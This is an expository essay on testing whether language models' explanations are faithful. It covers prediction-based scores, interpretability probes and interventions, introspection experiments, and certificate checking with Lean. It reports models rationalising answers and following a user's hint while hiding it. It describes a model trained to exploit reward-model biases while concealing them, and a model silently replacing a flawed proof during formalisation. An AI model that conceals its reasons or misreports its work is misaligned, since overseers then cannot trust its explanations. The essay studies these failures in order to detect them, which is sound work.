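The legal scholar Schauer (2009) points out in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies there is a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, though something else may outweigh that reason.

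Schauer adds that giving a reason commits the giver to a rule. If he tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, the friend may ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can still refuse, perhaps because he has run out of money, but he now owes the friend an explanation. Courts also commit themselves when they give reasons, but they don't always honour the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down agreements that barred sales of homes to people of certain races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when the state's courts enforce it. The Court was unwilling to apply that reason to racist wills and racially motivated complaints of trespass, although it covered them too.

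Schauer accepts that judges often decide first and look for legal support afterwards. The reasons they give still commit them, so even a judge's rationalisation can help lawyers predict her later rulings. A language model is under no such pressure, and a new conversation normally starts with no record of the reasons it gave in the last one. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue more broadly in *The Case Against Explainability* that giving reasons in law works mostly through its effect on a human decision-maker, who takes more care when she must defend her decision. They conclude that machine explanations cannot serve most of the legal purposes of giving reasons. So if a model's explanation predicts its later answers, this is not because the model feels bound by it.

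### Two predictions about the same model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measurement. They give a language model a description of a patient and record its answer and its explanation. A second language model, the predictor, then predicts how the first model will answer for a similar patient. It makes one prediction given only the first patient's description and the first model's answer, and another given the explanation too. The researchers then run the first model on the similar patient to see which predictions were right.

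The rise in accuracy from the first prediction to the second is the simulatability gain, since the predictor is trying to simulate the model. A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

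Suppose the predictor is right about 700 of 1,000 similar patients without the explanations and 780 with them. Its accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, so the NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. The explanations removed a net 80 of the 300 errors, although they may, for example, have corrected 110 and caused 30 new ones. A score of 0 means the explanations made no difference to overall accuracy, and a negative score means the predictor did better without them.

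Comparing against predictions made without the explanation matters because the model often gives similar patients the same answer. If a predictor is right 78% of the time, most of that accuracy may come from the similarity between patients.

The result also depends on which cases count as similar. Some earlier researchers inserted random words or had a language model rewrite the input, which can produce descriptions of patients who could not exist. If the new case is too different, the test measures something else. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model would give the bill, which isn't in the explanation.

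Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real tables of data and paired each case with another that differed in at most two features, such as age group and type of chest pain. They used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Three were medical, and the others covered incomes, employees leaving their jobs, the results of a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. They tested 18 models from five families and averaged the results over five predictors.

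### What the explanations were worth

The explanations helped the predictors with all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, as these six models illustrate:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
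| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict a changed answer too often. When the answer had stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. An explanation might have this effect just by sounding firm. To test whether a model's own explanation helped more than another model's, Mayne and colleagues replaced it with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

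The models' own explanations did slightly better than the substitutes in every family. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For the Gemma 3 models it was 35.0% and 33.2%. So explanations from a model that was not describing the first model at all gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Models trained on similar text may weigh the same features in similar ways, so a sensible account of the question could predict what most of them do.

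The remaining advantage of two to four percentage points is small but consistent, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the substitute explanation came from a source that had matched the model on only one question. A researcher who had studied hundreds of the model's answers might have explained its behavior better than the model did.

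### Explanations that misled every predictor

For about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

One of these explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women. The vehicle should again have continued straight under the stated principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, which GPT-5.2 did not mention in its explanation. The researchers recorded only one answer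 to each question, so chance may have affected the result, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

The models seem to have been worse at conveying relevant medical and economic considerations than at disclosing social biases. Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations misled every predictor when a given feature differed between the two cases and when it did not. In the income data, the rate was higher when education or occupation differed, but about the same when sex, race or age differed. In the breast cancer data, the rate was 1.83 times as high when the patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy.

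The moral dilemmas still had the lowest average NSG, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for the diabetes dataset. One Gemma model scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means that seeing its explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model that answers partly at random cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B the same questions repeatedly and estimated that even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The model scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

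### Asking a model what would reverse its answer

An observer can also ask the model to supply the similar case. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. The edits are counterfactual explanations like those for a bank's scoring model, but the model writes them itself. If the answer doesn't change, the model was wrong about what would change its answer.

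The models came from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. With the simplest instructions, the smallest LLaMA model reversed its own verdict on 3.0% of the reviews and the largest on 82.4%. For Qwen, the figures were 16.6% and 94.0%. The other task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The largest LLaMA and Qwen models reversed their verdicts on 87.2% and 93.7% of those examples.

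Across all conditions, each doubling of a model's size was associated with an average rise of about 12 percentage points, but the gains levelled off. On film reviews, the LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters already reached 79.9%, so three more doublings added less than three points.

Kalyvas and colleagues read the trend as evidence that larger models are better at explaining their own predictions. A simpler possibility is that larger models are better at editing text. Changing "dull" to "engaging" throughout a review will reverse the verdict of almost any competent classifier, and the editor doesn't need to know anything about that specific classifier. The substitution Mayne and colleagues used would help here too. If edits by other models reversed the answers just as often, the results would show little about self-knowledge.

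Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words that had caused the answer and then edit only those words. The edits then usually overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they did not reliably reverse more answers. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the explanations became more plausible but less faithful. The share of edits within the marked passages rose from 42.5% to 60.2%, while the share of reversed verdicts fell from 92.0% to 82.4%.

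An edit can succeed even when the original answer was wrong. In a sample exchange from the paper, the model wrongly answers that "a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "an animal is running outside". The model then changes "animal" to "cat" and its answer becomes "no", so it correctly identified a word that affected its answer.

### Training models to do what they say

When a model's explanation and its behaviour disagree, developers could train the model until they match. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose doing this as part of a wider programme of training for self-consistency. Developers usually reward a model for each answer separately, so GPT-5.2 could earn full marks for each of its two answers about the vehicle even though they don't fit together. Pres and colleagues would also score groups of answers. In one version, a consistent group scores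 0 and an inconsistent one −1, and the model learns to maximise

ordinary score + λ × average consistency score

where λ determines how much consistency counts.

Developers could train the model's explanations to fit its behaviour, so that GPT-5.2's explanation would mention sparing the women, or train its behaviour to fit its explanations, so that it would continue straight both times. The second approach would give a model something like the commitment that Schauer describes in judges, but it is only an improvement if the stated principle is good.

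Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the consistency score in useless ways, such as becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. An explanation like "I weighed all the relevant factors" is compatible with any later answer. To prevent this, they propose to keep rewarding helpful and specific answers as well. They also accept that consistency may reduce accuracy somewhat, and cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users. They argue that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers, so language models could do much of the scoring. That seems right for the dilemma about the vehicle, but less so for a long medical opinion.

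### Predicting an answer without knowing its cause

So far these tests work best on questions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues call extending them to free text an open problem, because an observer would have to decide when two differently worded replies count as the same. NSG also depends on the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five, improved by 4.8 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B improved by 11.9. All five were language models, so the scores don't show how much a doctor would learn from the same explanations. And because the score is an average, a doctor cannot use it to tell whether a particular explanation would have misled every predictor.

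Mayne and colleagues describe an explanation with an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful and one with an NSG of 0 as having no predictive benefit. But a true explanation can score 0 if it names a feature that all the similar cases share, or if the predictor had already guessed the rule.

A false explanation can also score well. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from a certain district but attributes its refusals to low income. Among 100 similar applicants, 90 have both characteristics or neither, and 10 have only one. A predictor that relies on the explanation will be right about those 90. If it was right about 70 without the explanation, the NSG is 0.20/0.30, or about 67%. That is far above the scores of all 18 models in the experiment, even though the explanation gives the wrong cause.

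Using real cases makes this more likely, because features that occur together in life also occur together in the test. A tester can separate district from income by changing one feature at a time, although Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for changing only one, which can miss the way features combine. The bank can look for the ten applicants who have only one of the two features, or create more such cases by altering a single entry in a real record. The explanation predicts the wrong answer in every one of these cases.

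## Checking a stated reason against the model's internal computation

A false reason can predict a model's answers if it usually occurs together with the real one. Someone with access to the model's internal numbers can look for the real cause more directly. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers, which each layer of the model changes in turn. Researchers can record these numbers, called activations, and change them while the model is running.

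A single number in a model's activations rarely means anything by itself, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". To find them, they train a second network to rebuild the activations from a few patterns at a time. They then read the texts in which each pattern is most active to decide what to name it.

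A probe is a small classifier that predicts one thing from the model's activations, such as whether the model will answer yes. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes, which is called an intervention.

An attribution graph shows which of a model's features influenced one another as it produced a particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, but there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The researchers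 then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the step through Texas.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph instead contained two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

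The model's account is a good justification of 95, since anyone can follow it on paper, but as an explanation it appears to be a rationalisation. The graph shows no carrying, though this is not quite proof because a graph can miss parts of the computation. An intervention on another text supports the exact route. The model was completing a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

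They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add by a different process, and nothing in its training made its explanations match its method.

The tests on text would probably have missed this. The model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so there was none to edit. Someone who believed the model carried digits would also predict its other sums correctly, unless it made mistakes that revealed its method.

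### Working backwards from a hint

The same researchers gave the model a problem in which it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model had no calculator and could not work out the cosine directly. The prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. (The cosine of 23,423 radians is actually about 0.76.)

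In the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the hint by the 5 in the next step. Suppressing the features for either number, or for dividing by 5, made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote chains of reasoning that led to those answers. But when a problem needed the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written calculation, and the model reached the correct root whatever the user suggested.

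A hint test could have shown that the answer depended on the 4. The graph also shows that the hint determined an earlier step, the 0.8. Without that information, an editing test might have made the chain look faithful, because the answer did depend on the written 0.8. If someone had changed it to 0.6, the model would probably have multiplied that by 5 and answered 3.

Internal evidence could be especially useful when a model has learned to conceal what caused its answer. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the software that scored its answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. In 50 continuations of an answer listing law schools, the model urged the user to call 911 to report crimes 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features related to the biases, these rates fell to 6% and 0%. But they already knew about the training,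 so this doesn't show how easily an auditor would discover such a concealed cause.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts its chain of thought, the chain may be an argument for that answer and not the way the model reached it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five open models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four sets of yes-or-no questions. For each set, they took 500 questions and recorded the activations just before the first word of the reasoning. They then subtracted the average for questions that the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes":

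w = average before "yes" − average before "no"

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe predicts "yes" for a new question if its activations point in a similar direction. Its score has the same meaning as the scores for the pneumonia networks, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Probe's score before the chain |
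|---|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Does a conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The probe did worst on the logic questions, probably because the models worked out more of those answers while writing. On the anachronism questions, it predicted even most of the larger Gemma model's mistakes. That model was right about 88% of the time, so a probe that detected only correct answers would have scored roughly 0.9, but the actual probe scored 0.999.

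Cox and colleagues then intervened by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The experiment also included equally large changes in random directions at right angles to w as a control, because any sufficiently large change disrupts a model, and a model answering at random will reverse about half of its yes-or-no answers. Changes along w reversed more answers than changes in random directions did, for every model and every set of questions.

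The reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. When asked about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model originally stated a true fact and answered correctly. After the intervention, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. In other cases, the facts remained correct but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. This text-based test suggests the models didn't need their chains. The probe showed that something closely tied to the answer was already present before the models wrote their chains, and the intervention gives some evidence that the models used it. That evidence is incomplete because the intervention continued while the model wrote its final answer, so the intervention may have affected that answer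 directly.

A model may still change an answer that a probe can predict early. When the researchers substituted a misleading chain of reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. In one model trained specifically to reason, the probe could predict answers to some extent, but the intervention rarely changed them. The latest reasoning models may therefore not settle their answers in the same way.

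### Detecting a hint that the reasoning omits

If the family doctor guesses "pneumonia" and the model also answers "pneumonia", the model may have followed the guess or reached the diagnosis without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to tell these cases apart. They call it motivated reasoning when a model changes its answer to match a hint and then rationalises the new answer.

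The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions and three open models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B). The hints were an expert's opinion, an answer presented as the model's own, and a tag marking one option as correct. To label the cases, they ran every question with and without the hint. They kept only chains of thought in which a keyword search found no mention of the hint.

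Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82 at predicting whether it would switch to the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested how well probes and GPT-5 nano, a small language model, could separate answers that followed the hint from answers that would have matched it anyway. GPT-5 nano was given the whole chain of reasoning and was told how the hint had been inserted. Probes applied before the chain did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Probes applied at the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

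This supports their claim that activations contain evidence missing from the text, although a stronger reader might have narrowed the gap. The probes may also have been detecting something else, such as whether the hint was right. A probe could do fairly well on that alone, because a model that usually answers correctly without help will usually reach a right hint's answer independently, but will usually give a wrong hint's answer because of the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not establish which features their probes relied on, or whether those features caused the answers.

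A hospital that can delete the doctor's guess and rerun the model doesn't need the probe. The researchers trained the probe on labels from such reruns, so it can at best reproduce the reruns' results. It would be useful for screening many cases with little computation, provided that the hints resembled those in its training data.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had pointed to. For Qwen on one set of questions, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, near chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returned to the hint as it approached its answer. But probes at the end of the chain could identify the hinted option even when the model had chosen a different one, so their success does not prove that the answer depended on the hint.

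### Concepts that match the reasoning

Researchers can also compare the features behind an answer with the features active after a chain of thought. If they match, it is tempting to conclude that the chain describes what produced the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether that conclusion is safe, using five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and four sets of questions. Their test worked as follows:

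1. Ask the model for an answer without a chain, and record the features active at the point where it answers.
2. Ask again after the model has written a chain, and record the features at the same point.
3. If both answers agree, find the features that were active both times.
4. Remove those features from the first run and see how far the probability of the answer falls.

If removing the shared features lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.25, their effect is 0.65. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect, so the shared features generally did matter. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of their effect. Only 54% of cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some features with large effects did not appear in the written reasoning.

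Compared with a test on text, this one can identify particular concepts that an answer needed, including unmentioned ones. It cannot show that the chain's steps made the model use those concepts, because the model could already reach the same answer without a chain. The effect also varied by layer, with differences as large as 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value across layers or the average. Showing every layer would be safer, since reporting only the highest value can make a weak explanation look better supported.

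### Whether models can observe their own states

This work would be less necessary if a model could report what had happened inside it. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise without watching her own behaviour. A language model would have something similar if it based its reports on internal information that an observer reading the same text lacked.

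An accurate self-report doesn't establish that the report was based on the model's internal computation. In one experiment, a model seemed to identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But Song and colleagues found that it generally reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting, which is the same guess anyone could have made from the prompt.

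Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used interventions to rule out such guesses. Lindsey added the pattern of activations for a word such as "dust" to the model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its output, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

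Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to answer yes in general, and found no such effect on unrelated questions. He cautions that the model may have made up other details in its answers, such as its description of one injected concept as "overly intense".

If a model often fails to notice concepts injected into it, its denial is weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 100 of 200 trials, and the model reports 20 of the injections and denies an injection in the other 180 trials. All 20 reports are right, but 80 of the 180 denials are wrong, so a denial lowers the chance that there was an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

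Later experiments give more evidence that some reports depend on internal states. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injection before asking about it. When they also explained how a model might detect it, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text the model locates it.

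Researchers disagree about what the models are detecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that models' reports track something unusual, but finds no evidence that models monitor their own activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) supports this view, pointing out that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input, so a report could be a response to either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

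Even Lindsey's positive results are about detecting planted concepts, which is much easier to verify than an account of why a model gave an answer. Training may improve such accounts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can learn to describe features and that privileged access improves the descriptions. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which similarity between models largely explained an apparent advantage in self-report. Similarly, substitute explanations did nearly as well as a model's own in the prediction tests. For now, a model's account of its own reasoning is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

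### How an internal explanation can go wrong

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those cases the graphs show only a small part of what the model computed.

The graphs also describe a substitute for the model. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes training more readable components to approximate parts of the original network. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features but didn't reproduce the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the remaining differences. It also copied the original's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, without explaining it, so the cosine graph shows how the hint led to 0.8 but not why the model attended to the hint.

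Interventions on the original model help correct for this. The way researchers carry out an intervention guarantees that some of its internal effects will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Interpreting the computation can also introduce error, because people name the features, group similar ones together and leave out weak connections until the diagram is simple enough to read. An engineer who expected the model to carry digits might label the route ending in 5 "the ones column" and the route near 92 "the tens column". Her diagram would then seem to confirm the model's account, but the labels would be her own rationalisation.

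She could test it by replacing the features for 6 + 9 with those for 1 + 2, while leaving the approximate route alone. The new last digit would be 3, with nothing to carry. If the model carried digits, its answer should fall to 83, because the tens column would be only 3 + 5. If the routes were separate, the answer should be 93, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 3. Writing down both predictions first would keep her from adjusting her explanation to fit the result. Lindsey and colleagues similarly finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

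### Checking without the model's weights

Recording or changing a model's activations requires its weights (the numbers learned in training) or help from someone who has them. Customers of closed models such as Claude normally receive only text, so they cannot run these tests themselves.

A hospital that runs an open model can check a stated reason against the model's internal computation. Cox and colleagues, Mirtaheri and Belkin, and Wang and colleagues all used open models, and other researchers had already published the feature networks that Wang's test needed. A simple probe needs several hundred labelled examples, but takes little computation to run after that. A graph takes more work. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained analyst can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, but this assumes that someone has already built the substitute model, and further checks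 take longer.

A hospital that uses a closed model would have to ask the supplier to run the test or let an independent auditor run it. Testing an open model instead would not solve the problem, because the two models may compute the same answer differently. The hospital's request should specify the model version, the cases, the intervention and the result that would count against the stated reason. Otherwise the supplier could choose a favourable example after seeing the results.

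If the supplier refuses, the hospital can still rerun the model without the family doctor's guess, though that would not show how the guess affected the diagnosis.

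## Justifying an answer by checking the answer itself

A hospital that cannot find out how a closed model reached an answer can sometimes check the answer directly. If the answer passes the check, the hospital has a justification for it, which for some questions is conclusive, but no explanation of how the model reached it.

Suppose a program receives the numbers 1071 and 462 and outputs 21 as their greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. It also outputs an equation:

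21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071

A user can check with a pocket calculator that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. She finds that 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21, so 21 divides both numbers. She also finds that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 7 × 462 and 3 × 1071, so it divides their difference, 21. A number that divides 21 cannot be greater than 21, so no common divisor is greater than 21.

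The equation is a certificate, and a wrong answer cannot have a valid one. If the program had output 7, it would have divided both numbers, but no equation of this form gives 7, because any sum or difference of multiples of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. If it had output 42, the first division would have failed, because 1071 is odd.

The proof is valid however the program found the equation. The program may have used Euclid's method of repeated division. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves no remainder. Working backwards through these steps gives the 7 and the 3. But the equation would justify the answer equally well if a language model had reproduced it from its training text or guessed it, so the certificate gives the user no reason to believe that the program used Euclid's method.

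### Certifying algorithms

Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues set out the general idea in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w. A separate, much simpler program, the checker, examines all three. Someone must also prove once that y is a correct output for x whenever the checker accepts. Users then have to trust the checker and that proof, but not the program that found the answer, which may be long, complicated and full of bugs.

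Mehlhorn had met such a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms that he helped build. One of its programs tested whether someone could draw a network on paper without lines crossing. An early version wrongly answered "no" for some networks, and a bare "no" gave users nothing to check. Later versions return a drawing with each "yes". With each "no", they return a part of the network that matches one of two patterns, which the mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski had proved impossible to draw without crossings.

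A certificate for "no" can be far longer than one for "yes". Suppose someone wants to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue, so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². For n = 7,824, a list of colours proves that this is possible, because anyone with a computer can check that no such triple has a single colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that no colouring works for 7,825, and their proof took up about 200 terabytes. A program can check the proof, but it is too long for a person to read.

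If a language model answers that a contract allows early termination and quotes the clause, a lawyer can look the clause up in a minute, although she still has to check that no other clause overrides it. If the model answers that the contract has no such clause, she has to read the whole contract.

### What Lean checks

A mathematical proof ought to be an ideal certificate, but checking a long written proof takes an expert weeks or months. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

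Mathematicians can avoid part of this work with Lean, a programming language for proofs. They write the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Many of those definitions and results come from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain. Language models can now write this code too, and the kernel checks their proofs by the same rules as proofs written by people.

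The software company noze, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), identifies three things that the kernel doesn't cover. An author may have added an axiom that assumes too much, or used a shortcut such as "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean go on without a proof of the current step. Both are easy to find because Lean can list the axioms and gaps behind a theorem. The formal statement may also not express what the author meant, and a person has to read it to find that out.

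For example, suppose somebody wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A correct formal version is that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If they leave out "greater than n", the primes 3 and 5 prove the statement for every n. Lean would be right to accept this proof, because it establishes the statement in the file, but it would look as if a one-line proof had solved one of the best-known problems in number theory.

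### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so OpenAI published results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the groups and a special case for another 27%.

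In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, about 42% of the main results (roughly 156 of 372) came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, readers have only the written argument. The company promises more formal proofs as it obtains them.

The first errors emerged within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Leech and colleagues rightly point out that such repairs are normal in research mathematics, but nobody can have read most of the 722 carefully in one day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable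 and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Such results may be common, since Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts close to his own field, found seven of them relevant, and found a Lean proof for only one.

Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that, for the results that do have Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. How much this matters depends on the statement. One manuscript claims that no zero of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a number theorist can read it in a few minutes and there is little room for a mistake. Someone outside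 OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. The risk is greater when a statement first needs pages of new definitions, because an error in any of them could change its meaning.

A Lean proof is not evidence that a result is new or important. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, each with a formal proof, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Mathematicians can also overlook the importance of a correct proof. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays a report from December that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs settles a harder problem than the one the company gave the model.

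### A correct theorem with a different proof

Lean can also verify a theorem without verifying the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this proof in Lean, it returned a sound proof that Lean accepted, but it had switched to the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so.

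Developers judge success by whether the Lean kernel accepts the code. A model revises its code until it passes, and nothing checks the code against the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model can succeed only by finding a different proof. A sign error like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts might therefore have disappeared during formalisation but stayed in the paper.

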